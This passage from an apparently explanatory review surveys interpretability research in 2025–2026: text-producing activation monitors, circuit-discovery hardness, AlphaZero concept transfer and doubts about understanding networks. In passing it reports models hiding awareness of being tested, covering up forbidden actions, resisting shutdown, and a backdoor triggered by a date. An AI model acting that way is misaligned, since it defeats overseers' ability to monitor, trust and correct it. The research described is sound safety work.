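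The result is striking for such a simple method, but the 8% is hard to interpret by itself. Some of the misbehaviour could be a side effect of the intervention, and Nanda and colleagues say that ruling this out is a core difficulty of such work. Subtracting other directions of the same length would show how much misbehaviour comes from the disturbance alone.

They present full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't argue that everyone should stop pursuing it, but they think researchers should validate even ambitious work on practical tasks. In one task they recommend, which comes close to testing understanding itself, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Amodei describes an exercise of this kind in which several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

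*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that this policy will gradually replace the goal of understanding. If interpretability has to compete with methods that don't use the model's internals, the work that survives will be the work that scored well, which may not be the work that explained the most. The Sonnet example supports the objection to some extent, since the direction worked even though nobody knew how the model recognises tests. But the SAE example supports the policy, because rising reconstruction scores had not shown whether SAEs were useful, and a few practical tasks largely settled the question.

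### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. This was more surprising, because the team had been the best-known advocate of fully reverse-engineering models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while translating its activity into text was going well.

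Lindsey's other reasons concern the models themselves. Much AI monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, overseers have to learn more from its activations. Part of the DeepMind team's 2025 advice also looks dated, because reading a model's reasoning was among the simple methods it recommended trying first. AI systems had also carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had represented internally when they acted.

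Both teams changed course because they decided that partial explanations were already useful and that complete ones were too far off to wait for. The reason was not a discovery that networks contain no readable structure. Lindsey's update came only weeks after Shone and Dunlap's work on readable neurons.

### Translating activity into text

A sparse autoencoder gives the investigator a list of active entries to interpret, while newer tools produce sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector from the residual stream and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original vector from that description alone.

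The two are trained together to make the reconstructed vector as close as possible to the original. In an SAE, training can pass the error back through the list of strengths and adjust each one slightly. Words can't be adjusted slightly, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out descriptions and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. This doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions, which matters because nobody knows what they would be.

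This procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Training could in principle produce a private code between two copies of a model, in which "a letter about gardening" stands for a quite different state. Starting both copies from a model that already uses words in their ordinary senses makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The descriptions can also contain padding. If the verbalizer writes "a nurse asking about a dose, probably in Ohio", and the reconstructor produces almost the same vector without the last three words, training does little to remove them, whether or not the model under study represents Ohio at all.

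Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions against facts they could verify. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they revealed details such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues. This shows that the descriptions carry information about the activity, but it is weaker evidence about what the model had inferred, because the verbalizer is also a capable language model. If the activity represented only "questions about doses", the verbalizer could still guess "nurse". The same doubt applies to powerful probes, which can infer things from the activity that the network never inferred.

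During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers confirmed their case studies by other means, such as changing the prompt or using a different interpretability technique. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. This is the strongest check because the right answer was known in advance and a plausible but false description would have misled the agents.

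*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises two further complaints, that a verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts an overseer wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activation that caused it. The second complaint doesn't apply to the Jacobian lens, which gives single words instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and combines these into one matrix for each layer. Since the result is a matrix multiplication, it is easy to calculate how much each entry of the activation vector contributes to each word. However, a single word can't express "the user seems to be testing me".

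Language models can also be trained to answer questions about their own activations, as with the Activation Oracles that Anthropic presented in December 2025. An investigator can ask about an important detail that a general description might omit. But the question itself may bias the oracle toward answering yes, so it would be sensible to ask the same question about activations for which the answer should be no.

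According to Lindsey's update, tools that turn activity into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. They help flag activity that deserves a closer look, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

### Naming, predicting and ruling out

Much of the disagreement over how well people understand large models comes from using different standards. The easiest standard is naming a model's parts, which researchers have done for a large and growing number of them. Few would have objected in 2025 when Amodei wrote that most neurons were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Cammarata now puts the share of neuron poles with one main job at about 90% in one large model. But a correct name can still be of little use, because knowing that a neuron responds to Colorado isn't enough to predict what the model will do next.

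Predicting behaviour is harder. Anyone can run a model to see what it does with a particular prompt, so an explanation becomes valuable when it predicts the effect of an untested change, or behaviour on a whole class of inputs. Researchers have made such predictions for a fair number of narrow tasks. They could change where Claude 3.5 Haiku broke a line by altering its internal representation of the character count, and change Llama's answers about months by transplanting its representation of a sum. In examples that Nanda and colleagues recommend, an investigator who thinks they know why a model resisted being shut down should be able to name a small change to the prompt that would stop the resistance. Comparable predictions from a model's internals are rare for behaviour in long, open-ended work, which people increasingly use models for.

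Ruling behaviour out is harder still, because a single exception makes the claim false. Testing alone can only limit how high the failure rate might be. If a model shows no failures in n independent tests, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, that is 3 in a million, or up to 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. This limit also assumes that the tests resemble the conversations. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032, which no test that appears to take place in 2025 would reveal.

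Hilton proposes estimating such small probabilities from the model's internals. Suppose, for example, that a model does something harmful only when a certain internal quantity exceeds 5, and that over 10,000 inputs the quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. None of those inputs is likely to come near 5, but the bell curve gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million of exceeding it. Now suppose that one input in 100,000 contains a trigger that adds 8 to the quantity. The true probability is then about 35 times higher, but 10,000 samples would most likely contain no sign of the trigger. To get the right answer, the investigator would have to find the trigger in the weights. Hilton's team has tried several estimation methods on transformers with one to four layers, which are tiny compared with the models people worry about.

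No one can yet rule out a behaviour in a frontier model by examining its internals, and some doubt that anyone ever will. In a podcast interview quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and suggests that a full explanation short enough for a person to grasp may not exist. In 2025, Anthropic's Amodei set a lower target than a guarantee, wanting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2026, the company was using its monitors, but its own team said they were not yet reliable enough to depend on.

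## Why do some researchers think deep networks are too complex to understand?

The guarantees that Nanda considers unrealistic would require a nearly complete explanation of a model. Some researchers argue that no method will provide one, or that people couldn't understand one if it existed. Most of their arguments apply to explaining everything a network does, but fewer apply to finding patterns across many units that people can understand.

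### Terabytes and paragraphs

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made an argument about compression in their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. It has three premises:

1. A large model's abilities depend on its weights, which take up terabytes.
2. An explanation that a person can grasp has to be very short, perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. Shrinking a description that much leaves out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

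They conclude that an explanation is unlikely to be both simple enough to understand and detailed enough for safety work. They add that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model instead. They quote a similar remark from 2018 by Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

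The second premise is the weakest, because nobody needs to hold a whole explanation in mind at once. Suppose a program returns telephone numbers for a million names, and its data take up 20 megabytes. One sentence can explain how it works: the program finds the name in an alphabetical list and returns the number beside it. That explanation contains none of the numbers, but a reader can use it to find any of them. It wouldn't help anyone notice that a single entry had been tampered with, but a second program could compare all the entries with a trusted copy, without anyone reading them. An explanation of a network could also be very long, provided it came in parts that people and programs could search.

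How well networks divide into such parts depends on the question. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and descriptions of those neurons would fit on a few pages. But describing every neuron that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would take almost three million words. A searchable explanation therefore helps most with narrow questions.

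Hinton's remark gives reason to doubt that a network recognises pedestrians with a short list of rules. The network may instead use a long series of fairly simple steps, each building on the results of the one before. People could still describe those steps, even though no programmer would have found the series by hand.

The third premise is harder to answer, and it also applies to population-level methods. A direction in a residual stream of 4,096 entries takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. A single direction for honesty is therefore an extreme compression of everything that distinguishes a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones, and it may work on typical cases but fail on unusual ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend such directions but don't apply their own point about unusual cases to them.

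### Molecules and the weather

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to the weather, living organisms and human minds. Each has a huge number of components that interact through weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole has properties that a few of the components would lack. Meteorologists don't predict storms by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they just chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if large models are systems of this kind, studying their neurons and circuits will explain little about their behaviour.

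These researchers question where to start interpreting a model, but they don't conclude that its activity is unreadable. They recommend representation engineering, the population-level approach that Hendrycks helped develop, because it looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. As evidence, they point out that models often behave much the same after entire layers are removed.

The layer-removal result has a simpler explanation. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream, so removing one layer leaves the updates from earlier layers in place. A model could therefore still work without that layer even if every neuron in it had a specific function.

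The comparison with weather is also flawed, because averages describe a gas well only when its molecules are interchangeable, and neurons are not. Swapping two nitrogen molecules changes nothing, but swapping the activity of a neuron for Colorado with that of a neuron for steamships would change what a model writes. Interactions between neurons matter, but they don't make the individual neurons irrelevant. Suppose an output is on when exactly one of two units is on, and each unit is on half the time, independently of the other. You can't predict the output better than chance from one unit, but you can determine it from both if you know how the output combines them.

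Hendrycks and Hiscott cite problems with earlier methods as evidence. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision, but one study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

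Some of the failures on the list also count against population-level methods. The list includes SAEs, whose dictionary entries are directions over many units. It also includes the neuron in BERT whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset, but Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for random directions. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour methods in which the investigator starts with a concept, and criticise those in which the investigator starts with the network's parts. This distinction is different from the one between populations and single units.

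The essay was also written before the 2026 evidence that many single neurons are readable, and before Anthropic began running monitors on model activity. Its judgment that interpretability had produced almost no useful results was harsh in 2025 and is harder to defend now, but its advice to begin with high-level patterns doesn't depend on that judgment.

### Running the system to see what it does

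A system is computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so that the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. A similar difficulty arises in a simple arithmetic procedure. It starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. The rule is deterministic, but in practice you find out how many steps a number needs by carrying them out.

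*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, applies this idea to AI. It draws on ecologists who argue that many ecosystems are irreducible because their parts interact and create new conditions that nobody could have listed in advance. An advanced AI system acting in the world would plausibly have the same features. If so, the most efficient way to find out what it does in a situation would be to run it there rather than study its internal data, and interpreting circuits would be a poor basis for a safety plan.

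As a cautionary example, the essay argues that the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the neurons up, failed because the brain is irreducible. A more ordinary explanation is that the researchers couldn't measure most of the connections they wanted to simulate. Developers of AI models, by contrast, know every weight. The essay correctly replies that better access to data doesn't make an irreducible system reducible, but the failure of a project that lacked the data is weak evidence of irreducibility.

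Irreducibility also leaves room for rough predictions. In the number game, tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so no sequence can contain two odd numbers in a row, including sequences that nobody has run. In a comment on *The limited upside of interpretability*, a reader called Erik made the same point about AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, an investigator might find that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment, and that changing the result of the check changes how the model behaves.

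The essay accepts that rough models can make reliable predictions. The gas laws predict pressure without tracking individual molecules, and an ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. But such predictions are limited in scope, and the essay favors basing them on game theory rather than on a model's internals.

The argument limits what population-level reading can achieve more than it undermines the method, because the method looks for rough regularities. In the comparison with gases, temperature is a useful summary because a law connects it to pressure and volume. A direction for honesty also summarises many units, but researchers still have no comparable law for how that direction will change over a long task.

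### Searching for the smallest circuit

A network of 20 neurons has about a million subsets of neurons, and a network of 100 has about 10³⁰. Researchers looking for the smallest subset that can produce a behaviour can't try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any faster method could be guaranteed to work. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which also form the MLP layers of transformers.

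In their terms, a circuit is a connected subset of a network's neurons. A circuit C is sufficient for an input x if it gives the same output as the whole model M when the other neurons are switched off:

C(x) = M(x)

They proved that it is NP-hard to find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons or report that none exists. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

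Other questions about circuits turned out to vary a good deal in difficulty:

| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | Hard | Harder still |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of neurons through which activity from another input changes the output to match | Hard | Hard |
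| Find a sufficient circuit of any size, and one neuron it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Easy | Unknown |

The hard tasks remain hard for shallow networks and for small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of approximation. For example, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and allowing a small chance of error doesn't help. These results rest on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly.

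Finding a circuit that is sufficient for every input is harder still, because even a proposed answer is difficult to check. You can check a circuit on one known input by running it and comparing its output with the model's, but to check it on every input you have to rule out failures on inputs you haven't tried. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why researchers find circuits that match a model on a test set but not elsewhere. Researchers can also translate the version for known inputs into satisfiability, a standard logic problem with solvers that often work well on large cases.

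### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The easy version of the task gives up more than it might seem to. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network of six parts and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1:

| Part | What it computes |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | Always 0 |

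The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. Parts v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. Several circuits reproduce this perfectly, but they are minimal in different senses:

| Circuit | What its minimality guarantees | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | At least one part is essential | Any number of useless parts |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any one part breaks it | Removing v₂ and v₃ together does no harm |
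| v₂, v₄ | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | A smaller circuit exists elsewhere |
| v₁ | No smaller circuit works | Another circuit of the same size |

A circuit with the guarantee in the first row is called quasi-minimal, and it is easy to find. If you remove the parts one at a time in a fixed order, the behaviour is present at the start and gone by the end, so removing one of the parts along the way must break it. By repeatedly halving the range, you can find such a part among 1,000 in about 10 checks. Making sure that every remaining part is essential, as in the second row, may take around a million checks.

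The circuit of v₂ and v₄ also shows that a minimal circuit may not be the only explanation. It computes x₂ indirectly, by combining x₁ with whether the two inputs differ. An investigator who found this circuit would give a correct account with no superfluous parts, but it would have nothing in common with one based on v₁.

Hadad and colleagues offer a partial answer to the problem of untested inputs. They feed the same input to the whole network f_G and to the circuit f_C, and use a program called a verifier to prove that

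‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a set distance of a known one, where δ is the largest difference they allow. On small image models, they found circuits with this guarantee, while circuits found by testing samples could fail after tiny changes to the image. The guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen images, and the models are far smaller than a modern language model. Still, it covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling can do.

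### Hard in the worst case

A hardness proof implies that no fast method is correct on every possible network, but trained networks may not be among the hard cases. Adolfi and colleagues analyzed the worst case because so little is known about how trained networks are structured. They accept that some trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also say that their results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks.

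Finding the weights that best fit a set of examples is also NP-hard in general, even for very small networks. Developers can still train enormous networks because they don't need the best possible weights, and researchers may not need the smallest possible circuit either. One popular method goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if the behaviour hardly changes without it. This method is fast, so it can't solve the hard problems in general, but Adolfi and colleagues note that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

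The comparison is imperfect because a developer can measure the error on new examples to see whether the weights are good enough, while an investigator has no equally simple way to tell whether a circuit will match the model on inputs unlike the ones tested. Investigators usually want a circuit so that they can predict what the model will do on such inputs.

Interpreting neurons as populations mostly avoids this difficulty. A computer can find a direction by subtracting one average from another, which takes one pass through the recorded activity, without searching through subsets of neurons. Population averaging, which Wu and colleagues used to find chunks, selects units one at a time, much like the easy task in the last row of the results table. The difficulty returns when someone wants to find the smallest set of units that carries a pattern, or to prove that an interpretation holds for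 every input.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

A computer that could find every pattern might still produce an explanation that people couldn't understand. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects physicists will soon have computer solutions they can't understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science".

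The argument is that training rewards a network for good results, whether or not people share the concepts it uses to get them. If nobody can express those concepts in terms people can use, people can't understand the solution, even when its answers are correct. Krenn still hopes that new tools, perhaps also based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) tested whether people can learn concepts that only a machine has. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person.

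The experiment depended on population-level reading because the researchers represented each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activation space. To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many continuations of the game. The researchers compared its activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along inferior ones. They looked for vectors that, at each step, had a larger dot product with the activity from the preferred continuation than with the activity from an inferior one. Of these, they chose the vector whose weights had the smallest total absolute value, which sets most of the weights to zero.

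Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned more from them than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

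The second filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activity on positions from its own games and from games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector better from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of patterns in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2% of the original set.

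Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three stages. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
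|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but the grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's ideas as new or "not natural".

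The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses averaging 0.85, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average would still be well above zero, but the evidence is weaker than the reported standard error implies.

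The experiment also had no control group. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that it matters much for players who look for such moves anyway. They could have tested for this effect by showing some grandmasters solutions to puzzles based on other concepts, much as they had used random positions to train the earlier version of AlphaZero.

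The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) described AlphaZero's new knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this for the concepts it tested, but the researchers had chosen those concepts partly because another program could learn them quickly. Some of the vectors they discarded may have been noise, and others may have represented ideas that neither people nor weaker programs could learn from a few examples.

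It is also uncertain how much the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. A player can benefit from an idea without being able to state it, but a physicist has to explain a result to colleagues. Newsroom America adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

This challenges population-level reading more directly than hardness or irreducibility does, because people may find a pattern and have no word for it. The researchers had found the vectors, and the vectors were useful for teaching, but nobody could name them accurately.

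### Language without separate rules

People may lack words for what a network represents even in a field they have studied for centuries. Linguists have traditionally described language with separate systems of rules for sounds, grammar and meaning. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that language models and brains instead seem to represent all these aspects of language together, in patterns of activity across many units. A network also learns regular forms like "walked" and irregular ones like "went" by the same process. Nastase, Zada and colleagues conclude that explaining how a population code produces language will take new kinds of theory, not just refinements of the old symbolic ones.

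One of their examples is the verb "drive". You can make someone happy, sad or worried, and you can drive someone crazy or bananas, but you can't normally drive someone sad. A linguist might look for a rule for which adjectives are allowed, but a model can learn how likely each one is. Suppose it scores adjectives after "drove her" by how far their vectors extend along a direction for losing one's composure, with 0.9 for "crazy", 0.8 for "bananas" and 0.1 for "sad". An adjective at 0.5 would be less likely than "crazy", rather than allowed or forbidden.

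Several influences can also combine. Whether people say "gave her the book" or "gave the book to her" depends on the verb, the length of each phrase, whether the recipient is a living thing, and what the conversation has already mentioned. A weighted sum could include all of these, while a rule based only on grammar would leave out most of them.

This argument is against one vocabulary for describing networks, and it leaves open whether people can understand them. Nastase and colleagues expect relations of sound, grammar and meaning to correspond to directions in activation space, which is close to what population-level researchers look for. They even consider language models, despite their size, a simpler account of human language than the alternatives, because so much follows from a single kind of learning.

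The case against symbolic descriptions is incomplete, because a network that learns only from statistics can still develop parts that follow a rule. For example, Llama answers questions about months by adding numbers, using the same 28 neurons that add days, hours and plain numbers. "Add the two numbers" is a good symbolic description of what those neurons do, even though the population code explains how they do it. Researchers therefore need to check case by case whether a rule describes part of a network well.

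### Which text the investigator uses

A description that fits one collection of text may fail on another. In the November 2026 post that questioned the new findings about neurons, testingthewaters concludes from this that how difficult a network is to interpret depends on the data. A researcher who uses only easy data will underestimate the difficulty.

Research on circuits supports the argument. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that a standard method finds markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define it. If the model handles both sets of prompts in the same way, at least one of the circuits describes that process poorly. If it handles them differently, neither circuit alone explains the behaviour. The verifier that Hadad and colleagues used doesn't solve this problem, because it checks a circuit the investigator has already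 found. *Certified Circuits* is about whether different data would have led to the same circuit.

The argument applies to population-level reading as much as to neurons. The average that defines a chunk and the contrast that defines a direction both depend on which examples researchers choose. Wu and colleagues tested their "cheese" chunk on a near-paraphrase of the first paragraph, which is about the most favourable choice possible.

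Unlike the argument from hardness, this one comes with a remedy, which is to test on more varied text. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should help you predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would. The post also suggests testing explanations on system prompts and on the documents that set out a model's intended character, since developers may especially emphasize these texts in training.

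The post also proposes inventing a random process with hidden states, showing the model a list of observations from it, and asking for the next one. The model can't have memorised the process, so it has to work out the pattern from the prompt. As in the experiments of Shai and colleagues, the investigator could calculate what an ideal observer would believe after each observation, and so would know what a correct reading of the activity should find. But testing can't cover every prompt, so a reading that passed could still fail on an untested input.
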